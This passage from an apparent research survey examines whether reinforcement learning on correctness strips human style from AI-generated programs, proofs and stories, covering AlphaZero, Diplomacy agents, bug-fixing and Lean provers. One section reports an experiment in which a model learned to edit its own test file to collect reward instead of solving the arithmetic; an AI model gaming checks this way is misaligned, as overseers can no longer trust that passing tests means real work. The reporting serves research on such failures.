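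In a second test, McGrath and colleagues estimated piece values from AlphaZero's evaluations. They fitted a formula to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win, using only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps, the formula's weights were close to the conventional values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

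AlphaZero's piece values are humanlike on a named measure, and human games can't be the cause, because it was trained without any. The obvious explanation is the game itself. A queen can reach more squares than a knight, so any player that learns to win will value it more. If a task's structure can produce human concepts this way, finding such concepts in a language model's discoveries isn't enough to show that they came from human text.

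The evidence about the other concepts is weaker. A formula that predicts king safety shows that information about king safety is available in the network, but the network may not use it, or may contain something else that varies with it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They could barely predict some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Because they began with a list of human concepts, their test could not have found concepts that people don't have.

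AlphaZero's openings also became recognizable. White's most common first move is to advance the king's pawn two squares, and Black has 20 legal replies. At the start of training, AlphaZero gave four standard replies a combined probability of 20%, the same as any other four. By 60,000 steps, it gave them about 80%.

AlphaZero arrived at these openings by almost the reverse of the route humans took. In recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone began with the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, top players used a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 first moves equal probability, then favored fewer of them. The entropy of first moves, which measures how evenly the choices are spread, rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits for humans and fell from 4.32 to about 3 bits for AlphaZero. The final figures aren't directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training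 deliberately adds some randomness to its moves.

In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black can answer with a pawn move, the traditional choice, or with a knight move known as the Berlin defence. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two. They trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. In two runs, the final network gave the pawn move a probability of 86% to 89%, and in the other two it gave the Berlin defence 89% to 93%.

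This is the clearest example in these systems of what happens to a choice that barely affects the score. Each run settled firmly on one answer, and chance decided which, much as training in Lochab and colleagues' small experiment collapsed onto an arbitrary correct output. Human players, by contrast, generally thought for decades that the Berlin defence was slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, made it fashionable. A network trained on games from before then would probably have inherited that preference. Still, both replies that AlphaZero settled on are respectable human moves. Play learned without human examples can stay within the range of human practice if the game rules out most alternatives.

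### Ideas that were new to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have. They used positions where two late versions of the program chose different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with inferior ones it had explored, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated them. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

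They filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether that version then chose the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was novel, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

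Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests were small. The first three players each had 12 puzzles per test, and the fourth, who had 16, improved by one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing the solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier.

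In one position, AlphaZero's plan involved advancing a pawn that sheltered its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". In another, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then continued to develop the other pieces. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts behind these moves were connected with ordinary ones, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. The way AlphaZero combined and prioritized them seemed new.

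Schut and colleagues speculate that human players learn principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, which bias them towards certain plans even in positions where the principle doesn't apply. AlphaZero never learned such principles from people. If they are right, most of the concepts that AlphaZero shares with human players come from the game itself, while human teaching accounts for some of the emphasis that people give these concepts and AlphaZero doesn't. But AlphaZero's unusual plans also tend to win, so they may result from its greater strength, and a strong enough program that began with human games might find the same plans.

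### Conventions in Diplomacy

Many chess positions have a best move whatever the opponent's habits, but a good move in the board game Diplomacy depends much more on what the other players expect. Seven players compete for control of Europe and reveal their moves simultaneously, and an attack often succeeds only if another player supports it. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk to each other, so they rely on shared habits to predict who will cooperate with whom.

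*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy through self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. With seven players, its results depended on which agents it played. A single agent based on human data lost by a wide margin against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA among agents based on human data did no better than average.

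So DORA had learned a consistent way of playing that was very different from the human one, rather than simply failing to learn the game. Each way of playing worked best among players who shared it. The researchers concluded that Diplomacy may have a wide range of equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nothing in the rules leads self-play to the equilibrium that people use.

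A later agent, Diplodocus, also trained by self-play but used human games as well. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a training procedure that closely follows DORA's, with a few important changes. Diplodocus started from a network that imitated human games, and it chose its moves with a version of *piKL*, a method that penalizes an agent for departing from the human-imitation policy. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy follows the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with the human-imitation policy as the reference model, the value of a move as the reward and λ in place of β.

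Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move is worth 0.1 more. The agent chooses the unusual move 23% of the time with λ at 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time with λ at 0.01. Diplodocus kept the human-imitation policy fixed during training but used a range of values for λ, so it learned from both humanlike play and more heavily optimized play.

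Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games. Agreement with human conventions helped here because the opponents were human.

These results support the second part of the claim better than chess or Go does. When a task allows many conventions, a system trained without human data can end up with one that people don't use. Names and layout in a program are such conventions, since nothing in mathematics requires a loop counter to be called "i".

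However, they don't show that a language model's human habits survive on their own. Diplodocus had an explicit penalty for departing from human play, so its human influence wasn't an implicit regularizer. It also had a human starting point, but the tournament results alone don't show whether that would have been enough to keep its play humanlike without the penalty. A Diplomacy agent also loses points if it misjudges its opponents' habits, whereas FunSearch's evaluator doesn't score naming conventions.

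### One matrix problem, two kinds of search

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers, so they are more closely matched than AlphaZero and FunSearch. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) describe AlphaTensor as a modified AlphaZero that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search.

AlphaTensor treats the problem as a single-player game. A three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor, records which products of matrix entries contribute to each entry of the answer. Each move subtracts a simple piece from the tensor, and each piece stands for one multiplication. The player tries to reduce the whole tensor to zero in as few moves as possible.

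A human discovery shows what the output looks like. The ordinary method of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices A and B needs eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. One of the seven is

(a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂)

and its result contributes to two entries of the answer, the top left and the bottom right. In AlphaTensor's format, this multiplication becomes three lists, each of which is (1, 0, 0, 1). The lists specify which entries of A to add, which entries of B to add, and which entries of the answer receive the result. Strassen's whole method is seven such triples, or 84 numbers.

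A person found this method, but anyone who looked only at the 84 numbers would struggle to see why it works. The numbers would look much the same if a machine had found them. We can therefore learn very little from the constructed object in this problem about whether its discoverer had human habits.

AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 and works for complex numbers, so we can't rank the two systems by these counts. We can still compare what each one produces for a person to read.

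| Layer | AlphaTensor | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Network weights, which people can't read directly | Language model weights, which people can't read directly |
| Search program | Code by the researchers | Human code with extensive changes by the language model, including descriptive names and comments |
| Constructed object | Lists of coefficients | Lists of coefficients |

The search program is the only layer where AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve clearly differ, but the comparison is uneven. AlphaEvolve produced readable code because its designers asked a language model for code. AlphaTensor's proposer never wrote a program, so it has no code whose readability could be compared.

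AlphaTensor's designers allowed it to use only whole numbers from −2 to 2 as coefficients, so the tidiness of its coefficients has a source other than the proposer, as with AlphaEvolve. To learn what human training data contributes, researchers would need a system that learns without human examples and also writes search programs.

### Readable proofs from synthetic training data

AlphaGeometry comes closer to that comparison because it contains a language model trained on synthetic data. Chen and Jiang report that the system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The language model generates possible additions to the diagram, such as a midpoint, and a *symbolic engine* applies fixed geometric rules to derive everything that follows.

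The language model learned from more than 100 million synthetic problems. To create them, software drew random diagrams, used the symbolic engine to derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to what it depended on. If a proof needed a point that the problem's statement didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. The model therefore learned what to add without studying human proofs.

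The finished proofs are nevertheless readable. One example is the proof that if two sides of a triangle, AB and AC, are equal, the angles opposite them are equal too. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then deduces that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, because AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and the triangles share the side AD. The angles at B and C are therefore equal. A student could have written this proof, although the language model contributed only the midpoint.

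The other steps are humanlike because the engine's rules about congruent triangles and equal angles are the ones people learn at school. This suggests a rival explanation for humanlike discoveries in general. People choose the language a system must use to express its results, and that language may make the results humanlike whatever the proposer learned from. This explanation also fits AlphaEvolve's circuit, which chip designers could check because it was in Verilog, and the cap set programs, which had to fit into a Python skeleton that a researcher wrote.

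However, using a language designed by people doesn't always keep a discovery's unscored properties humanlike. The search that led to the Lion optimizer built its programs from familiar mathematical functions, but still filled them with redundant statements. The difference probably depends on how much freedom the language allows. AlphaGeometry's engine permits only certain kinds of step, and its formal language has little room for expressive names or explanatory comments, whereas Python allows gibberish names, misleading comments and calculations whose results the program never uses. Lean, the language AlphaProof uses for its proofs, also allows many proofs of the same statement.

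The output language can therefore explain why each line of a result is intelligible, but not why the system chose that line over others the language allows. Individual steps in an AlphaGeometry proof may be familiar even if the whole proof is longer or less direct than a person's. Anyone who knows chess notation can read AlphaZero's moves, including those whose purpose a grandmaster can't see.

Variable names could help separate the effect of human training data from the effect of the output language. Python variables need names, but a program runs the same whether a variable is called "discretization_loss" or a random string of the same length. Researchers could train one model on human code and another on synthetic programs with random names, then give both the same evaluator and prompts. If only the first model produced descriptive names, the human training data would be the cause, because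 both models would be writing in the same language.

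## Training experiments: what reinforcement learning on correctness does to style

In theory, reinforcement learning on correctness can remove human habits that a language model learned in pretraining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this quite directly in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained models to fix bugs, then compared the size of the models' changes with the size of people's.

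### Repairing a program or replacing it

The data came from RunBugRun, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming competitions. Each example has a problem statement, a buggy Python program, unit tests, and a human-written fix. Damani and colleagues trained on 22,000 examples and tested on 500 others, with no problem appearing in both sets.

They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in different ways. One copy learned through *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce examples, in this case the human fixes. Another learned through RLVR, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. They instructed every model to correct the buggy code rather than rewrite it from scratch.

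The size of a change doesn't affect the RLVR reward, so it is an unscored property. To measure it, the researchers aligned each fix with the buggy program and counted the tokens the model had inserted or deleted, so replacing one token counts as two.

The RLVR model became much better at passing the tests, but its edits were extremely large. The researchers read its output and found that it had learned to write whole new programs despite the instructions. The supervised model made small changes, as people do, but its accuracy barely improved.

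In one example, a buggy program tries to store the result of sorting a list, but Python's sort method changes the list in place and returns nothing. The program also uses the wrong symbol for powers. The supervised model corrected the symbol but missed the sorting mistake. The RLVR model discarded most of the program and tried a different approach inside a new main function, but its answer was also wrong.

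The experiment doesn't show why training favoured rewriting. A plausible cause is that the model's rewrites passed the tests, and so earned the reward, more often than its repairs did. For a model that has seen many solutions to competition problems, writing a new one may be easier than finding the mistake in someone else's. The change was also quick, since training took only about 170 updates, with 128 problems per update and one pass through the data.

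Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a habit that the model already had. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes over-editing as a common problem when language models repair code, and proposes a reward that accounts for the size of the edit. A complete rewrite can also be ordinary as code, since people often write competition solutions from scratch and the new program may have ordinary names and layout. It differs from the human examples only when judged as a bug fix.

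### A reward for looking human

Damani and colleagues' own method, VARL, adds a second model that learns to tell human fixes from machine ones. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model that fixes bugs, called the *generator*, writes eight fixes for a buggy program.
2. The unit tests mark each fix as right or wrong.
3. The second model, called the *discriminator*, reads the problem, the buggy program and the fix, and estimates the probability D that a person wrote the fix.
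4. A fix that passed the tests earns a reward of D. A fix that failed earns 0.
5. GRPO makes the fixes that earned more than their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
6. The discriminator trains on human fixes and on machine fixes that passed, so it keeps up as the generator changes.

An ideal discriminator would give each kind of fix the value

D = h / (h + m)

where h is how often that kind occurs among human fixes and m is how often it occurs among the generator's passing fixes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of human fixes are small repairs and 10% are rewrites, while the generator's passing fixes are 30% repairs and 70% rewrites. A repair then has a D of 0.75 and a rewrite only 0.125, so a successful repair earns six times as much.

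Training stops favoring either kind of fix once the generator's mix of repairs and rewrites matches the human one, because D is then 0.5 for both. If repairs grew to 95% of the generator's fixes, D would be about 0.49 for a repair and 0.67 for a rewrite, so training would bring some rewrites back rather than push the generator toward ever smaller edits.

With an ideal discriminator, the generator's average reward is

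pass rate × (1/2 − Δ/4)

where Δ measures how far its passing fixes are from human fixes, from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 2 if they don't overlap. A wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks, but a model could still earn more by giving up a little accuracy for a closer match.

VARL raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as plain RLVR did, and the sizes of its edits closely matched the human distribution. Training with the discriminator's reward alone kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

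So the RLVR model didn't have to rewrite programs to do well on the unit tests. Humanlike edits could score about as well, but training on the score alone still moved the model away from them. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on the prior to preserve an unscored property during reinforcement learning, at least when the property may correlate with success. We can't extend the result to names or comments because the researchers measured only edit size, though the discriminator saw the whole program and could have influenced those too.

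### Ominous stories and a test file that the model could edit

Damani and colleagues also trained a model to write stories from Reddit prompts. The reward came from another language model, which compared each new story with a human story for the same prompt and chose the better one. For the final evaluation, a stronger model judged the stories and labelled 15 features, such as tone and pacing.

VARL raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%. Plain RLVR won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of the RLVR stories were also overwritten, which was very rare with the other methods. A judge that compares whole stories may prefer ominous ones, in which case tone was part of the score, so bug fixing gives better evidence about unscored properties.

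Supervised fine-tuning did badly here too. It lowered the win rate and moved the stories' features further from those of human stories, because the model's writing was often incoherent and repetitive. So training on human text does not guarantee humanlike output, even when the text is exactly the kind the model has to write.

In a third experiment, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and return both its solution and the file that would test it. It was supposed to leave the test file unchanged, but the reward came from running that file, so the model could earn the reward by changing the test. With plain RLVR, the model soon learned to do this and stopped doing the arithmetic. With VARL, cheating increased briefly around the 30th update and then fell almost to zero, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it. True accuracy rose from 20% to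 60%.

The examples in this experiment came from another language model, and 10% of them involved cheating. The result therefore shows that mostly honest examples can discourage cheating, but it provides little evidence about human style.

Damani and colleagues used the story and arithmetic tasks to test whether a KL penalty could have the same effect as VARL. They first trained a model on the examples, then applied RLVR with β at 0, 0.001 or 0.01. On stories, a stronger penalty kept the output somewhat closer to human writing but reduced the gain in win rate, and even the strongest didn't match VARL. On the arithmetic task, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at all three settings, compared with 1% for VARL.

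They explain this by saying that the penalty works on individual tokens, while style and cheating are properties of the whole output. This can't be the full explanation, because adding up the token-by-token divergences and averaging over the model's outputs gives exactly the divergence for whole outputs. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was weak compared with the reward. Cheating earned 1 and an honest failure earned 0. At the KL-penalized optimum with β at 0.01, that difference multiplies the odds of cheating by e¹⁰⁰.

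### The language a model reasons in

Reinforcement learning can also change which language a model writes in. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. The company applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it examples of well-written reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages.

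For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more consistent but slightly lowered performance. So mixing languages may have helped a little, or the extra reward may have interfered with learning to solve the problems.

In the more recent *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught several models to reason in Greek and found no such drift. Before training, none of 1,000 reasoning traces was in Greek, even when the question was. After supervised fine-tuning, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time.

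The researchers then trained one of the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy but not the use of Greek. Afterward, 98.2% of the traces were still in Greek, while the share of answers that did not follow the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%. That share stayed flat in a control run with random rewards, so the accuracy reward did change the model's behavior, but without disrupting its use of Greek.

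This result is more impressive because these models need 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens for the same number of words in Greek as in English. A fixed token limit therefore leaves less room to reason in Greek, which, if anything, should have favoured a return to English.

The two cases are compatible. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no supervised training in a consistent style of reasoning, whereas the Greek model had just learned its habit from tens of thousands of examples. The amount of reinforcement learning may also have differed greatly. Other language models had written almost all of the reasoning in the Greek model's training data, so its habit wasn't really a human one. But the experiment supports the general idea that reinforcement learning can leave an unscored habit unchanged, wherever the model got it.

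Kirouane and Petrocheilos also repeated one supervised training run with three random seeds. Average accuracy varied from 68.7% to 76.4%, but the language of the reasoning, which was not scored, stayed Greek every time.

### Sentences, paragraphs and semicolons

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured smaller habits of style. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue stories from public-domain books and compared its continuations with the real ones. A language model supplied the reward by grading each continuation against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for writing these rubrics until expert human writing scored above model writing.

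They also tried multiplying the rubric reward by another reward, computed by a short piece of code. The code measures features such as sentence length and punctuation, and gives a higher reward when they are close to those of the original continuation.

| Measure | Human authors | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
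| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rubric score (human = 10) | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

With the rubric reward alone, average sentence length doubled, from well below the human average to well above it. Semicolons went from rarer than in human writing to more common, and the number of paragraphs fell. Adding the code reward brought all three much closer to human writing without lowering the rubric score. As with the bug fixes, the model could have earned the same score in a more human style, but training on the score alone didn't produce that style.

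The repair was incomplete, since dashes remained rare and vocabulary became slightly less varied. The starting model already wrote shorter sentences than the human authors and used about a sixth as many semicolons, though part of that gap may reflect the age of the books. Even so, staying close to this model's prior would not have made the stories humanlike on these measures.

The rubric reward doesn't check correctness, and the grader may have scored long sentences higher. Another experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence of what happens to unrewarded qualities. They trained the model to write missing sections of scientific papers, using one set of rubrics as the reward, and graded it on that set and two others.

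| Rubrics | Before training | After training on set 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| Set 2 | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| Set 3 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The model improved on the criteria it trained on and became much worse on the second set. Further training that included the second set brought that score back up to 10.4. One possible reason for the fall is that the instructions asked for a section of roughly the same length as the original, so adding more of one quality left less room for others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes this kind of shared constraint. However, the third score didn't change, so not every omitted quality suffered.

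Training a model on style grades from a language model could make its writing less human while its style score went up, because model judges can favor model-written text. When Li and colleagues asked leading models to compare a section of a paper written by its human authors with one written by a model, the judges preferred the model's section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. Counting semicolons is a crude measure of style, but it doesn't have this bias.

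### When reinforcement learning stays closer than imitation

There is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning often changes a model more than reinforcement learning does, although these results might suggest that reinforcement learning is especially bad for a model's earlier habits. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare the two methods at the same level of success on the new task.

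The models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their ability on unrelated tests, while the supervised models lost a lot of theirs as they improved on the new task. The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning produced a much smaller divergence for the same gain in accuracy.

A toy experiment shows how this can happen when several answers are equally good. A small network was given a picture of a handwritten digit and had to output any even digit if the pictured digit was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 2 and 8 were just as correct as 4, so the choice among them was unscored.

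Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct choice, and mostly strengthened answers that the network already tended to give. Supervised fine-tuning used labels from an arbitrary mixture of correct answers, which could be far from the network's own mixture. But with labels chosen to be as close as possible to the network's original preferences, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So forgetting depends more on how far the learned answers are from the starting model than on which training method is used.

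*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. In its simplified mathematical model, the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on the starting distribution having several separate peaks. With a single peak, supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting. A language model that can write in many styles is probably closer to the case with several peaks.

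*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of the same model on mathematics, either with reinforcement learning on correct answers (RLVR) or with supervised training, and then tested how consistently each could play a character. The score fell from 3.19 for the original model to 3.06 after RLVR and 2.53 after supervised training. When each RLVR prompt included a randomly chosen character and only correct answers were still rewarded, the score rose to 3.41. Variety in the prompts can therefore protect a model's range of styles without any reward for style.

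This is compatible with the result on rewritten bug fixes, partly because Shenfeld and colleagues measured closeness to the *starting model*, while Damani and colleagues measured closeness to *people*. Supervised training on human fixes makes a model more like people even if it damages unrelated skills.

A small divergence can also hide a large change in one habit. Suppose a model goes from rewriting 30% of buggy programs to rewriting 90%, and nothing else about its output changes. A programmer using it would notice the difference immediately, but the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues measure would be only about 1 nat for a whole program, or 0.005 per token in a program of 200 tokens.

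### Length bias in the training formula

Some changes of style come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the answers. Leaving aside the limits it puts on large updates, each answer contributes

(advantage / number of tokens) × (sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens)

so every token in a long answer has less influence than a token in a short one.

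Suppose a correct answer has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Weight on each token |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.01 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0025 |

Training reinforces short correct answers more than long ones and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, the model's wrong answers can therefore keep getting longer. Its correct answers may get longer too, because the same weights produce both.

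Dividing every answer by the same constant, instead of by its own length, removes the bias. If a model becomes wordier during reinforcement learning, we need to know which formula its developers used before concluding that the correctness reward removed a human habit. Damani and colleagues' summary of their objective doesn't divide by length. If their code does the same, this bias didn't cause the rewritten programs.

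### Training the proposer during the search

EvoTune and ThetaEvolve train the language model while it searches for programs, so selection and changes to the prior happen together. The experiments described so far trained a model first and then examined what it wrote.

EvoTune, described in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025), begins with a search much like FunSearch's. At intervals, it splits the programs that came from the same prompt into higher- and lower-scoring halves and pairs programs across them. It also pairs working programs with failed ones. Training then makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

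On bin packing, route finding and a puzzle about fitting blocks into a grid, the 50 best programs from a search with a model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher on average than the 50 best from a search with a fixed model. This held for all three small language models the researchers tried.

Two features of EvoTune should limit drift. It uses a strong KL penalty, in a form that discourages the model from abandoning outputs the original model would give. Each round of training also starts from the original model, so weight changes don't accumulate across rounds. However, the training data includes high-scoring programs from every stage of the search. If those programs have drifted in style, the retrained model can learn that style.

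*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) has fewer of these safeguards, since it uses GRPO with no KL penalty and no reward for variety. At each step, the model writes 16 new versions of each of 32 parent programs, and the evaluator's scores serve as rewards. Using an 8-billion-parameter model, the system slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result for packing 26 circles into a square. Its arrangement is asymmetric, unlike AlphaEvolve's. We shouldn't attribute the asymmetry to reinforcement learning, because a search using models that weren't being trained had already found a very similar arrangement.

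Nobody appears to have measured the style of the programs from either system. Surina and colleagues report the programs' scores and measure variety by counting the different scores EvoTune finds, so two programs with the same score count once even if one is much easier to read. Wang and colleagues also compare scores. Replacing every variable name with a meaningless one would not change any of these results.

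Wang and colleagues trained a model during one search, then used it without further training in a new search, where it made faster progress than the original model. A good test of how training changed the proposer's style could use these two models, giving both the same parent programs and comparing the names, comments and length of what they write.

Such a comparison is especially worthwhile for ThetaEvolve because of how the system penalizes repeated programs. It gives a reward of −0.3 to any program that matches one already in its database. The check ignores comments, so adding one doesn't avoid the penalty. As described, though, a program with one renamed variable would count as new and receive its full score. Most attempts to improve a record-breaking program fail, so a renamed copy of a good parent could easily earn more than the rest of its group. Training would then reward the model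 for changes that have no effect, such as new names or statements that do nothing, although nobody intended to score them.

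## Corpus measurements: machine-written Lean proofs beside human ones

Formal proofs come with a checker that ignores style and a large body of human work for comparison, both of which most of the training experiments lacked. Mathlib, Lean's human-reviewed library, contains more than 255,000 proofs (Kripner and Straka, 2026, *NanoProof*).

### What Lean checks and what reviewers check

People and language models usually write Lean proofs as a series of *tactics*, commands that each carry out a step of the argument. Lean turns the tactics into a *proof term*, which records the whole argument in detail, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that term.

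*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a small example, a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first establishes that a ≤ c, labels this claim "h3", and then uses it to reach the conclusion. The kernel would accept the proof with any other name for the claim, or without a separate claim.

Getting a proof past mathlib's reviewers is much harder than getting it past the kernel. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) groups the reviewers' criteria into five qualities: good use of results already in the library, suitable use of automation, clear structure, well-chosen statements, and conformity with mathlib's conventions. One contributor proved a result that mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced the proof with a single line.

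Caldwell asked language models to score 218 pairs of proofs on these qualities. Each pair contained the first version of a contribution and the version reviewers eventually accepted. The best model scored the accepted version higher 80.8% of the time and the weakest 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' scores therefore partly match reviewers' preferences, although repeating a test changed between a fifth and nearly half of the verdicts.

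The study affects how we should use mathlib as a reference, although it doesn't compare human proofs with machine proofs. Mathlib's reviewers effectively score these qualities, which the kernel doesn't check. If a machine-written proof is less tidy than mathlib's, that may be because nobody reviewed it, and a person's unreviewed proof might be just as untidy. Human Lean code written for a research project outside mathlib is often a fairer comparison.

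### AlphaProof's strange proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a network trained on human text with search and reinforcement learning modelled on AlphaZero. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe three stages of training:

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, from which the researchers had removed all Lean code.
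2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in mathlib.
3. It tried to prove or disprove statements from a collection of about 80 million, most of which a language model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical prose. The network suggested tactics, a tree search tried them out, and the network then trained on the proofs and disproofs that the search found.

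AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and a geometry system solved a fourth. Together they reached a silver-medal score.

Throughout the third stage of its training, 10% of each batch still consisted of human proofs from mathlib. This should have helped preserve a human style, and many RLVR experiments lack this safeguard.

AlphaProof's reward also depends on proof length, not just validity. Each tactic lowers the reward by one point, which encourages short proofs. But when a proof splits into independent branches, only the longest one counts. If one branch has ten tactics and the other has four, adding six useless tactics to the shorter branch doesn't change the reward. A tactic that performs a dozen steps also lowers the reward by the same amount as a tactic that performs only one.

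Hubert and colleagues didn't measure the style of AlphaProof's proofs, but their paper's supplement includes six of them. The shortest is easy to recognize as mathematics. It proves an inequality from the 2020 IMO by applying a standard result about weighted averages and then calling an automatic solver.

The other five look very odd. Four of the six proofs use "and" as a variable name, where a mathematician would normally use a letter such as x. Some commands have two or three pairs of brackets around them for no apparent reason, and one proof writes the number 1 as "01". Another proof, in the middle of calculating an integral, splits into two cases, one in which real numbers exist and one in which there are none.

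Names and unnecessary brackets have almost no effect on whether a proof is valid, so they are a good test of whether training on human text keeps unscored properties humanlike. Training clearly did not keep them humanlike in these proofs, despite the continuing supply of mathlib data. The dense tactics are weaker evidence because the reward encouraged packing many steps into one command.

We can't tell how much of this strangeness came from reinforcement learning. The network saw no Lean code in its first stage of training and only a small amount in its second, so it may never have learned mathlib's style well. Comparing the same network's proofs from before and after the third stage would help settle this, but the supplement prints none from before. The sample is also very small, and the researchers chose which proofs to print.

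Kripner and Straka's much smaller prover, NanoProof, trains in a similar way and also has a reward for proofs with short branches. In one run, software that deletes unnecessary tactics could simplify 59% of its proofs longer than one tactic. Kripner and Straka also randomly rename the hypotheses in some of the training proofs. This teaches the network that names don't matter to the logic, but it probably also weakens any human naming habits.

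### How far machine proofs can shrink

Seed-Prover, another system trained by reinforcement learning, produced a 4,357-line proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 IMO. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *ProofOptimizer* that it had 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart. Some of that difference is normal for formal proofs, since a person writing in Lean would also have to spell out details that a mathematical reader could fill in, but much of the proof's length turned out to be avoidable.

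Gu and colleagues built a system that shortens Lean proofs without human examples of how to do it. A simple program first removes tactics that change nothing. A language model then proposes shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid proof becomes the starting point for the next round. They measured length in Lean tokens, counting long names the same as short ones and ignoring comments.

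| Proofs | Source | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 87% |
| PutnamBench, undergraduate competition problems | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 57% |
| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover | 49% |

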